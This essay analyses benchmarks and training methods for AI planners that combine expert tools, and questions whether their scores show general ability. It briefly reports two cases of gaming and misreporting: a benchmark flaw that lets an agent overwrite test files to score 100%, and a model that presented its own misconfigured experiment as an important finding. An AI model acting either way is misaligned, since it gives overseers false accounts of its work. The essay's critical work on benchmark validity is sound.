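N is the number of training tasks, R is the reward for a plan, and P(plan) is the plan's probability. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the parameters that would raise log P(plan) fastest. The baseline b is a moving average of earlier rewards.

Suppose the task is to name the object in a noisy photograph, and the planner chooses between two plans. It has a 30% chance of choosing to denoise the photograph and then classify it, and a 70% chance of choosing to classify it straight away. The longer plan would score 0.70, the shorter would score 0.35, and the baseline is 0.50. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the choice depends on a single parameter, the log-odds of the longer plan, and the step size is 1.

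1. The planner happens to write the longer plan, which earns 0.70.
2. The reward is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 above the baseline.
3. For a choice with a probability of 0.30, the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, so the parameter rises by 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14.
4. The probability of the longer plan rises from 30% to about 33%.
5. If the newest reward has a weight of one tenth, the baseline moves to 0.52.

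The baseline matters more when the planner writes the shorter plan. Without it, the reward of 0.35 would be positive, so the update would make this worse plan more likely and cut the probability of the longer one to about 28%. With it, the reward counts as −0.15, and the probability of the longer plan rises to about 31%. The updates point in the same direction on average with or without a baseline, but they vary much less with one.

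A single moving-average baseline may work poorly for OpenAGI because its three metrics have different ranges. If the baseline is 0.50 for every task, even a perfect text-to-image plan, with a CLIP Score of about 0.3, gets −0.2 after the baseline is subtracted, so training makes that plan less likely. A failed plan would get −0.5, so training should eventually favor the good plan, but RLTF made only 10 passes through the training tasks, which may be too few.

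### Allowing only real tools and matching types

A language model writes text in tokens, normally choosing each from tens of thousands. Constrained decoding removes every token that would break a rule. Ge and colleagues stored the tool names as a tree, so after "Image" the planner could continue with "Classification" or "Denoising" but not an invented name.

When the planner completes a tool's name, software looks up that tool's output type and builds a new tree of only the tools that accept this type and are not yet in the sequence.

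The method also handles tasks with two inputs by using beam search, which keeps several partial sequences at once. These are normally competing candidates, but here they can be parallel branches of one plan. For example, one branch can restore the photograph while another fills the gap in the question.

### How much RLTF added

Before RLTF, each model learned to imitate hand-written plans through ordinary fine-tuning. The training set was a random 10% of the tasks (18 or 19), and fine-tuning made 200 passes through it.

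| Planner | Parameters | A few examples, no training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and RLTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.77 billion | 0.0829 | 0.2105 | 0.2544 |
| Vicuna-7B | 7 billion | 0.1428 | 0.2239 | 0.3018 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 13 billion | 0.1817 | 0.2967 | 0.3735 |

RLTF raised the overall score by 21% for Flan-T5, 35% for Vicuna and 26% for LLaMA. Some of this gain may come from constrained decoding rather than the rewards, because Ge and colleagues describe constrained decoding only for RLTF. If the fine-tuned models planned without it, the comparison changes both the training and the decoding. Testing the fine-tuned models with constrained decoding would separate the two effects.

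The overall score also doesn't show a serious weakness in Flan-T5. After RLTF, it scored 0.6978 on image restoration but only 0.0655 on tasks with text outputs, which make up most of the benchmark. With a few examples and no training, it had scored 0.2488 on text. If each metric is weighted by its number of tasks, Flan-T5 does better with examples alone (0.226) than after RLTF (0.116), while LLaMA improves from 0.229 with examples to 0.281 after RLTF.

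### Whether small trained planners beat large ones

Ge and colleagues concluded that smaller models with suitable training can outperform much larger ones. LLaMA scored 0.3735 after RLTF, well above GPT-4's 0.2378 with no examples. But for that score, GPT-4 had no training on the tasks and no list of tools. With tool descriptions it scored 0.3717, almost level with LLaMA, and with a few examples it scored 0.5281.

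Ge and colleagues also wrote that LLaMA approached GPT-3.5, which scored 0.3772 with examples. The scores are close only when the three metrics have equal weight. When each task counts equally, GPT-3.5 scores 0.408 and LLaMA scores 0.281.

The results for the open models support the claim better. Flan-T5 with RLTF scored 0.2544, while the fine-tuned Vicuna, a model nine times its size, scored 0.2239. Both had trained on OpenAGI tasks. However, constrained decoding may again have helped only one of them, and Flan-T5's lead came entirely from image restoration.

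The test was also easy to train for because Ge and colleagues drew its tasks from the same 185 combinations as the training tasks. A planner might train on naming the objects in a noisy photograph in German, then face the same request in English. It could do well by learning which tool goes with each phrase, and it never had to use an unfamiliar tool. The results therefore show that training can partly make up for a model's small size within a narrow family of tasks, but not that it makes a small model a better planner in general.

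### Rules for the whole plan

In Formal-LLM, Li and colleagues instead use software to convert their grammar of input and output types into a pushdown automaton. This is a simple machine that moves between states and keeps a stack, a list that changes only at the top. The stack records what the unfinished plan still needs. If the planner chooses visual question answering, for example, the automaton adds an image and a text to the stack, and the planner must then choose a source for each.

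At each step, the prompt contains a numbered menu of permitted tools, and the planner replies with a number. Unlike constrained decoding, this method needs no access to the model's token probabilities, so it also works with commercial models. If the plan reaches a dead end, the software returns to an earlier step and removes the choice that failed.

The table compares each planner with and without the automaton. The commercial models received a few examples without the automaton and none with it. For the open models, the first two columns show RLTF alone. The scores are averages over tasks, so they can't be compared with Ge and colleagues' overall scores.

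| Planner | Valid plans without automaton | Score without automaton | Score with automaton | Score with automaton and RLTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76% | 0.4662 | 0.4914 | – |
| Claude-2 | 47% | 0.3773 | 0.5420 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 71% | 0.3345 | 0.4846 | – |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 47% | 0.3101 | 0.4498 | 0.5390 |
| Vicuna-7B | 29% | 0.2009 | 0.4824 | 0.5162 |
| Flan-T5-Large | 24% | 0.3111 | 0.4451 | 0.5321 |

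With the automaton, every plan was valid. For all three open models, the automaton alone did better than RLTF alone, and the combination did best. The two probably complement each other because the planner learns little from a plan that can't run. When every plan runs, each reward helps the planner learn which valid plans work better.

Surprisingly few of the RLTF planners' plans were valid, given that constrained decoding already matches types. This is probably because constrained decoding works forwards and compares only neighbouring tools, so it would allow a plan that ends with a picture when the user wants a sentence. The automaton starts from the required output and has to work back to the inputs the user supplied.

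On tasks with text outputs, however, GPT-4 scored 0.6307 with examples and 0.5102 with the automaton, so the examples apparently gave it information that the type rules don't cover. The automaton helped most on branching tasks, where every planner had scored zero without it. On these tasks, GPT-4 scored 0.2876 with the automaton, and LLaMA scored 0.4163 with both the automaton and RLTF.

These results also compare small models with large ones more fairly, because every planner used the same automaton. Flan-T5 with RLTF beat the untrained GPT-4 by 0.5321 to 0.4914 but lost narrowly to Claude-2. These margins are small for a test that probably had only about 17 tasks, since all the percentages of valid plans match multiples of one seventeenth.

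Unlike type rules, most requirements are not easy to write down. When Li and colleagues tried the approach on TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning trips within limits such as a budget, the share of GPT-4's plans that met every requirement rose from 0.6% to 9.2%. They attribute the remaining failures to the difficulty of the tasks and the quality of their automaton.

### Training agents for GTA-style tasks

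Later researchers trained planners that accept images and tested them on GTA. They needed far more training tasks than people could write, so they used language models to generate most of the data.

*Multi-modal Agent Tuning* (MAT) trains a planner to imitate GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini wrote requests, specified or produced the files they needed, and solved the tasks with real tools. It then removed tasks that failed its own checks, which reduced the set from 23,500 to about 20,000. The smaller planner learned to reproduce the reasoning and code at each step, but not the final answers, so that it would learn to call tools rather than guess.

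Planners trained to imitate another model came close to that model's score but did not exceed it. On GTA, training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 42.31 to 53.85, while its teacher, GPT-4o mini, scored 57.69 with the same tools.

The method in *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning*, called SPORT, lets the planner try several actions and learn from the comparison. At each step, the planner proposes five actions, software runs them all, and a language model picks the best. The chosen action then forms a pair with each of the four others, so a task with four steps produces 16 pairs. Training on these pairs minimises the following loss:

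loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(good)/π₀(good)) − log(π(bad)/π₀(bad))])

Here π is the probability of an action under the new planner and π₀ is its probability before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the planner may move from its starting point. Suppose training raises the good action from 20% to 30% and lowers the bad one from 40% to 30%. The ratios are 1.5 and 0.75, so the bracket equals log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41.

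SPORT raised the MAT-trained planner's score from 53.85 to 60.26. Much of what the planner learned may have been how to write working code. The code failed in 82% of the rejected actions but only 18% of the chosen ones, and the share of the agent's code that ran successfully on GTA rose from 84% to 92%. The judge's choices matched those of human researchers 82% of the time.

The planner's own attempts seem to have been important. A separate test used the same amount of preference data, but treated GPT-4o mini's old runs as good and the planner's actions as bad, and the score rose only to 55.13. SPORT's best result came from a planner that had already trained on MAT's 20,000 tasks, so its description as a method without pre-collected data applies only partly to that result. Starting from the original Qwen2-VL-7B, SPORT also reached 55.13.

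*MATRIX* combines the two stages on a larger scale, with 28,500 tasks for imitation and 11,000 preference pairs. Its main results table lists a GTA score of 65.38, but the average over five runs was 63.26, with a standard deviation of 4.78 points. The runs varied because web searches and calls to OpenAI's models did not always return the same results. Other agents that use live search probably vary by a similar amount, so one run of each is not enough to tell which is better.

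The result of one MATRIX ablation (a test that removes part of a method) is uncertain because its scores may come from an earlier paper. MATRIX reports that removing the automatic checks on the training data lowered the GTA score from 65.38 to 50.00, and it reports 13.33 on a second benchmark. *Multi-modal Agent Tuning* had already reported the same two scores for the same ablation with a different base model. In that paper, the checks added only 2.56 points.

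*Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* presents TraceR1, a planner trained to predict several steps ahead. In the first stage of training, the reward depends on how well the predicted sequence matches a reference sequence, with a penalty for repeated actions. In the second stage, software runs the first predicted step and rewards the planner if the result is correct.

TraceR1 also replaces RLTF's moving average by generating a group of attempts at the same task and comparing each reward with the others in the group. A text-to-image plan would therefore be compared only with other plans for the same picture, which avoids the problem of metrics with different ranges.

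Most of TraceR1's gain on GTA appears to depend on the second training stage, in which the planner's steps are run. The base model scored 49.2, and the planner scored 50.2 after the first stage and 56.7 after both. The first stage's accuracy reward covers the type of each action but not its inputs, which were the main weakness Wang and colleagues found on GTA. Testing the second stage alone would show whether predicting ahead in the first stage adds anything.

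### Which scores are comparable

| Method | Base model | Training signal | GTA before | GTA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAT | MiniCPM-V-8.5B | Imitation of GPT-4o mini | 33.97 | 52.56 |
| MAT | Qwen2-VL-7B | Imitation of GPT-4o mini | 42.31 | 53.85 |
| SPORT | Qwen2-VL-7B | A model's preferences between actions | 42.31 | 55.13 |
| SPORT | Qwen2-VL-7B after MAT | A model's preferences between actions | 53.85 | 60.26 |
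| MATRIX | Qwen2-VL-7B | Imitation, then preferences | 42.31 | 63.26 (mean of five runs) |
| TraceR1 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Match with a reference, then results of running a step | 49.2 | 56.7 |

The table gives only answer accuracy, because papers on such training, including *ReGRPO*, define tool accuracy in different ways.

The MAT and SPORT rows are the most comparable because all the planners used the same tools. MATRIX uses very similar tools but repeats the earlier scores for untrained models, so its live searches ran at a different time from those models' searches. Its 3-point lead over SPORT is weak evidence of a better method because it is smaller than MATRIX's own standard deviation.

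TraceR1 started from a newer and stronger model than the others, so comparing their final scores doesn't show which training method worked better. Its results table leaves out SPORT and MATRIX, which both scored higher than TraceR1 on GTA with an older base model. Many of the other scores in the table come from earlier reports, so the best-controlled comparison is between TraceR1 with and without its second training stage.

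GPT-4's original score of 46.59 is not comparable with these results, because it came from different agent software and covered 172 tasks. The MAT, SPORT and main MATRIX scores all match multiples of 1/156, so they probably cover only the 156 tasks with a single right answer.

With the same tools, SPORT's small trained planner scored 60.26 on GTA and the much larger, untrained GPT-4o scored 57.05, a difference of only five tasks. GPT-4o did better on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web searches and documents such as spreadsheets, scoring 33.40 to SPORT's 20.61. As with OpenAGI, the small planner competes best on tasks close to its training.

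### Holding the planner fixed

GPT-4o's GTA score rose by 15.5 points when it was run with different agent software, more than the 11.5 points that Qwen2-VL-7B gained from training on 20,000 tasks. But the tools, the instructions and probably the set of scored tasks all changed together, so it's impossible to tell from these results which change raised GPT-4o's score.

The tools can also be stronger than the planner. *MATRIX* uses GPT-4o mini as its tool for answering questions about images, so a planner with 7 billion parameters can pass a difficult picture to a more capable model. If the untrained planner had the same tool, the gain still comes from training, but the final score depends on both models. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a weaker image model would show how much it contributes to the score.

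Removing the images cut the MATRIX agent's score from 63.56 to 8.67, which confirms that few GTA tasks can be solved from the text alone. The result doesn't show whether the planner or one of its tools extracted the information from the images.

VisualToolBench compared models with and without tools. Removing the tools lowered GPT-5's performance but slightly improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A ranking based only on scores with tools could not show this difference.

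### When an expert helps and when it hurts

A tool can correct some of a planner's mistakes and spoil some of its right answers. If a planner is right on a share p of tasks by itself, and tools fix a share f of its mistakes and spoil a share h of its right answers, the change in its score is:

change = (1 − p) × f − p × h

Suppose tools fix a fraction f = 30% of a planner's mistakes and spoil a fraction h = 10% of its right answers. A planner that is right half the time without tools gains 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10, or 10 points. One that is right 80% of the time loses 2 points, because it has fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil. The break-even accuracy is f/(f + h) = 75%. The same expert model can help an older planner and hurt a newer, more accurate one, unless the newer one learns when not to use it.

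The small average effect for Gemini could hide larger effects in both directions. If tools fixed 12 answers out of 100 and spoiled 14, the score would fall by only 2 points, even though the tools had affected 26 answers. Comparing results for each question, as *OpenVisTool Bench* does, would show whether this happened and on which kinds of question the planner should call a tool.

Experts seem most useful when they supply something the planner can't reliably produce itself. A web search can return facts the planner never learned, and a program can perform an exact operation, such as removing a hum from a recording. Enlarging a small part of an image may also help a planner that accepts images, by making fine detail easier to read.

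An expert model is more likely to worsen results when it does something the planner already does well, or when it discards or invents information, as captioners and colourisers can. Sun and colleagues found that irrelevant tools can also distract a planner.

The same reasoning applies to image generation. The MATRIX toolbox uses Stable Diffusion, which dates from 2022, and a current model that generates images itself would probably gain little from it. GTA's answer score leaves out image-generation tasks, so it can't be used to test this.

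An experiment that removes the planner's tools usually also shortens its instructions and gives it fewer turns to reconsider its answer. A stricter comparison would keep the number of turns the same and let the planner inspect the image again without tools. If it did as well as it had with tools, the extra turns would explain the gain.

MAT and SPORT used the same toolkit in training and testing, and TraceR1 also trained with that toolkit. Their gains could come from getting better at deciding when to call a tool in general, or from familiarity with these specific tools and their input formats. Replacing the object detector after training with an unfamiliar one that has a different name and inputs would help distinguish between these explanations.

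## What the scores say about general capability

Ge and colleagues named the benchmark OpenAGI because they wanted it to help researchers develop and assess artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can handle almost any intellectual task a person can. Whether a high score is evidence of such broad ability depends on what else could produce that score.

### The case for recombining skills

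People usually approach an unfamiliar problem by combining skills they already have, and Ge and colleagues hold that machine intelligence should be able to do the same. In their scheme, each expert model is a skill and each plan is a combination of skills. A planner that writes a good plan for a new task would then show some of the ability people use to handle new problems.

This is a reasonable argument, and their artwork on the theme "Gao Shan Liu Shui" illustrates it well, though it is a single example and was not scored. GPT-3.5 seemed to lack information about what the phrase meant and what a traditional Chinese painting looks like, so its plan began with two web searches. It then used the results to write a prompt for the image generator. Neither a search tool nor an image generator could have done this alone.

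Ge and colleagues call AGI a broad research problem with no single defined path to a solution, and they present combining language models with expert models as one promising direction. They say the platform is meant to help measure planning and task-solving, a narrower aim than its name suggests.

### What construct validity means

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as how far a benchmark score is evidence for claims about an ability. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things they can't observe directly, such as personality. The paper examines four parts of a benchmark: the ability, the task that stands in for it, the metric and the claims based on the results. It applies this division to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the same division works for OpenAGI.

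| Part | GSM8K | OpenAGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Multi-step mathematical reasoning | Planning by combining skills |
| Task | Answer school maths problems | Plan how to restore, describe or translate the data in a short request |
| Metric | Exact match with the answer | Three similarity scores |
| Broadest claim | Logical reasoning | An ability that matters for general intelligence |

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for school maths, but want a clearer argument before anyone extends the results to logical reasoning. Inferring general intelligence from OpenAGI scores is a larger extrapolation, because the benchmark covers only a narrow set of image and text tasks.

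### A lookup table for OpenAGI's tasks

One way to check a benchmark is to look for a method that would do well despite obviously lacking the ability being tested. OpenAGI's requests follow a fixed pattern that names every defect and the desired output, so a table with one rule for each of the 14 expert models is enough to choose the tools.

| Words in the request | Expert model |
|---|---|
| "low-resolutioned" | Super-resolution |
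| "noisy" | Denoising |
| "blurry" | Deblurring |
| "grayscale" | Colourising |
| "clozed" (a word is masked) | Filling in a masked word, once per mention |
| "caption" | Captioning |
| "class label" | Image classification |
| "object names" | Object detection |
| "generate a image" | Text-to-image generation |
| "summarization" | Summarising |
| "sentiment" | Sentiment analysis |
| "image" and "question" | Visual question answering |
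| "document" and "question" | Question answering |
| "in German" | Translation |

One task supplies a "noisy grayscale image" and asks for the "object names in German". Four rules apply, and they select the denoiser, colouriser, object detector and translator, which are exactly the models a correct plan needs.

Another task supplies a "blurry image and clozed English query" and asks for the answer in German. The table selects models for deblurring, word filling, visual question answering and translation, which are again the right tools, even though this plan is non-linear.

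The remaining step is to order the tools, and their input and output types determine much of that order. In the first task, the detector turns an image into text, so both restorers must come before it and the translator after it. The only choice left is whether to denoise or colourise first. In the second task, the deblurring and word-filling models work on separate branches, so either can run first. The types would also allow the planner to translate the question instead of the answer, but a rule that translation always comes last prevents this. A fixed ranking of all 14 tools, with the restorers in the better of the two orders that Ge and colleagues compared, would be enough to order the tools in every plan.

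A programmer could write this table in an afternoon. It would choose the right tools for essentially all 185 tasks, so a high score on OpenAGI doesn't show whether a planner is flexible or just matches words. The table would be much less useful for requests that don't name the steps, such as GTA's question about boxes of eggs.

A good reply to this objection is that a person wrote the table, using some understanding of the tasks. A language model has to infer that "grayscale" calls for a colouriser, and many models in 2023 could not do even that reliably. When the prompt included the tools' names and descriptions but no worked examples, GPT-3.5 had an overall score of 0.1907, Vicuna-7B 0.0884, LLaMA-2-13B 0.0572 and Flan-T5-Large 0. LLaMA had scored 0.1533 without the tool list, so the longer prompt apparently lowered its score. One printed answer to a restoration request just repeats that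 the user needs to find the blurry image and then the regular image.

Failure on such a task is therefore more informative than success. Suppose a flexible planner would pass 95% of the tasks and a word matcher 90%. Passing one task raises the odds that an agent is a flexible planner rather than a word matcher by only about 6% (0.95/0.90), while failing one cuts those odds in half (0.05/0.10).

A failure is evidence of poor planning only if nothing else caused it. The printed tool descriptions omit deblurring, and the parser's printed list omits the word-filling model, so some of the low scores may have little to do with planning.

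### Finding a tool instead of choosing one

OpenAGI has a fixed set of tools, whereas people with a new problem often have to find out what tools exist. *Enhancing Open-Domain Task-Solving Capability of LLMs via Autonomous Tool Integration from GitHub* (Lyu, Cong and colleagues, 2025) introduces OpenAct, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and use tools themselves. Its questions come from seven fields, including finance, chemistry and computer vision. One asks for the energy of a chain of six hydrogen atoms with given distances between them. The agent has to find suitable software on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, then install and run it, often with incomplete or incorrect instructions.

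The 113 basic questions draw on 21 software projects, and each comes in three versions, for a total of 339. The versions differ only in what they reveal about the right project, so they isolate the effect of having to search. The table shows how often OpenAgent, Lyu and colleagues' own agent, found the right project.

| Information in the question | Right project found |
|---|---|
| The project's web address | 96% |
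| A hint about the field or keywords | 66% |
| No hint | 32% |

Some projects counted as wrong might also have done the job, so 32% may be slightly too low. But the drop is large enough to show that finding the tool was a major part of the difficulty, and giving the agent a fixed list of tools removes that part.

With GPT-4 as its language model, OpenAgent gave the right final answer on 47.3% of tasks (Lyu and colleagues call this the pass rate). A simpler GPT-4 agent with the same possible actions reached 24.6%, and GPT-4 without tools reached 19.5%. In chemistry, however, GPT-4 scored 68.2% without tools, while OpenAgent scored 34.9% with them. Lyu and colleagues suggest that requiring tools for questions a model can already answer creates new chances for error. All these results come from models of the GPT-4 generation, and current agents would probably do much better.

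The best argument for giving agents a fixed menu of tools is that it separates planning from searching and tests every planner under the same conditions. It also makes results easier to reproduce. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that GitHub projects change, which could alter OpenAct's results over time. Many useful agents also need only a fixed set of tools. But a score from a fixed menu can only support claims about how well an agent chooses among known tools, not how well it handles problems for which nobody has selected tools in advance.

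### Familiar tasks, weak experts and published answers

OpenAGI's test tasks for trained planners were also close to the training tasks, and a rough calculation shows how close. Take the task of captioning a noisy, grey photograph in German. Seven other tasks on the list differ from it in only one respect: four add or remove a defect, one asks for English, and two ask for a different kind of output. If the training set is a random 18 of the other 184 tasks, the chance that it includes at least one of these seven is:

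1 − (166/184 × 165/183 × … × 160/178) ≈ 0.52

More than half of such test tasks would therefore have a near twin in the training set. Ge and colleagues could fairly answer that this is what recombination means, because the planner has seen "noisy" and "German" in training but never this exact combination. A harder test would leave German out of training altogether and then introduce the translator with a short description.

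Lyu and colleagues' test of learning from experience is even closer to repetition. OpenAgent answered 51 questions about two projects, saved notes on what had worked, and then answered the same questions again. Task success rose from 47.0% to 82.3% with GPT-4, and from 17.6% to 58.8% with GPT-3.5, which used GPT-4's notes. The notes clearly helped, but the results don't show whether they would help with new questions.

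Weak expert models can also lower the score of a good plan, although Ge and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing familiar data. Weak experts rarely raise the score of a bad plan, so they cast more doubt on low scores than on high ones.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, suggest a further safeguard of including a program that solves every task automatically, to prove that the tasks are set up correctly. For OpenAGI, the lookup table could be that program, and it could also supply the hand-written plans needed to separate planning mistakes from weak tools. A planner that only matched the table's score might just be matching words.

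Models may also have trained on the answers. Ge and colleagues published their tasks and data online under an open licence, and took the photographs and texts from datasets that were already public. Bean and colleagues warn that test material is likely to end up in training data even when developers act in good faith. They report that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and consider this a likely sign that the models had trained on the originals.

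OpenAGI is partly protected against memorisation because its planner never receives the photographs, so memorising their labels would hardly help. The planner could still memorise the requests and any published plans, but this is unlikely for models that came out in the same year as the benchmark. The risk is greater for newer models, and for benchmarks such as GTA, in which a planner could recall the answer itself. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks secret and checking for leaks, and they also mention generating new tasks. New tasks would be easy to generate for OpenAGI, but if they combined the same defects and outputs, the same lookup table would solve them.

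### Why high plan scores and low task success can both be right

GPT-4's tool F1 on TaskBench ranged from about 82 to 97. Three years later, the best agent on TOBench completed only 41% of the tasks. TaskBench gives partial credit for plans that are never run, often for requests that spell out the steps, whereas TOBench counts a task as complete only if the finished work passes every check. The gap in scores therefore doesn't mean that planners got worse or that one of the benchmarks is wrong.

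The scoring rule alone can create a large gap in scores. Suppose an agent makes a poster in six steps: it reads the brief, picks a photograph, removes the background, writes a slogan, places it and saves the file. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, its average score with partial credit would be 90%. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance that it gets all six right is only about 53% (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), the same as for six independent checks on TOBench.

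An agent can have a low task success rate even when its individual steps are quite reliable. To complete 41% of tasks, it would have to get each step right about 86% of the time if the tasks had six steps, and about 97% of the time if they had thirty.

Independence is an assumption, however, and the result depends heavily on it. In each of these cases, every step is still right 90% of the time:

| How the mistakes fall | Finished posters with no mistakes |
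|---|---|
| All on the same 10% of posters | 90% |
| Independently of each other | 53% |
| Never two on the same poster | 40% |

Mistakes probably cluster to some extent in real work. An agent that misreads the brief may pick the wrong photograph and then write the wrong slogan, while an easy brief may cause no trouble at any step. Agents can also repair mistakes. If this agent caught and corrected half of its mistakes, each step would be right 95% of the time, and the calculation that assumes independent steps would give a task success rate of 74%. Single-step reliability is therefore a poor predictor of task success, which researchers have to measure by running whole tasks.

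### How common flawed benchmarks are

Similar problems affect language-model benchmarks more broadly. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 of them from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were open to dispute. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

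The exact percentages are less certain than they look. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. But small classification errors would not change the finding that most papers skipped statistical tests.

Zhu and colleagues checked ten popular agent benchmarks for two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity means that a passing result shows the agent completed the task. Seven benchmarks had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported their results.

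| Benchmark | What it tests | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Customer service | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing passes 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Paid software jobs | The agent can overwrite the test files | 100% is possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | The tests use too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
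| OSWorld, browser tasks | Using a computer | Websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low for one agent |

The do-nothing agent on τ-bench beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Like the lookup table for OpenAGI, it can score well without the ability the benchmark is supposed to test. The OSWorld result shows that benchmark flaws can also make agents look worse than they are. Benchmarks that use live websites or services, such as TOBench, face the same risk.

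Zhu and colleagues picked well-known benchmarks, not a random sample, and none of the ten focuses on combining expert models, so their counts don't give the odds that OpenAGI or GTA has a particular flaw. They do show that widely used benchmarks can have flaws. More recently, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI had reviewed another eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and didn't have enough information to judge the other four.

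### Benchmark scores and real work

Another way to test what benchmark scores mean is to compare them with the quality of real work. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, and it also gives models tasks that its employees do, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff grade the output as they would a colleague's.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that on Epoch AI's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees. If an index built from many benchmarks can miss a gap this large, a single benchmark of closely related tasks is a much weaker basis for judging general ability.

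One possible reason is that an index averages different abilities. Lee shows this for the two models' predecessors in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Fable 5.1 164. But Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 in software engineering, while GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. Models with similar totals can therefore suit different jobs.

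The 17-point gap is not very firm evidence by itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same kind of test. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65% in that round, so the index and the work tasks agreed. The round had only 11 tasks, all from one organisation. With so few tasks, a large difference on two or three could account for much of a gap between averages.

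Epoch AI's percentages also include partial credit, and Hong and colleagues stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failed task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employer would reject such a report even if most of it were sound.

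The test changes as models improve, which makes scores harder to compare over time. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the average score could then stay at 65% even as models do more and more of the work.
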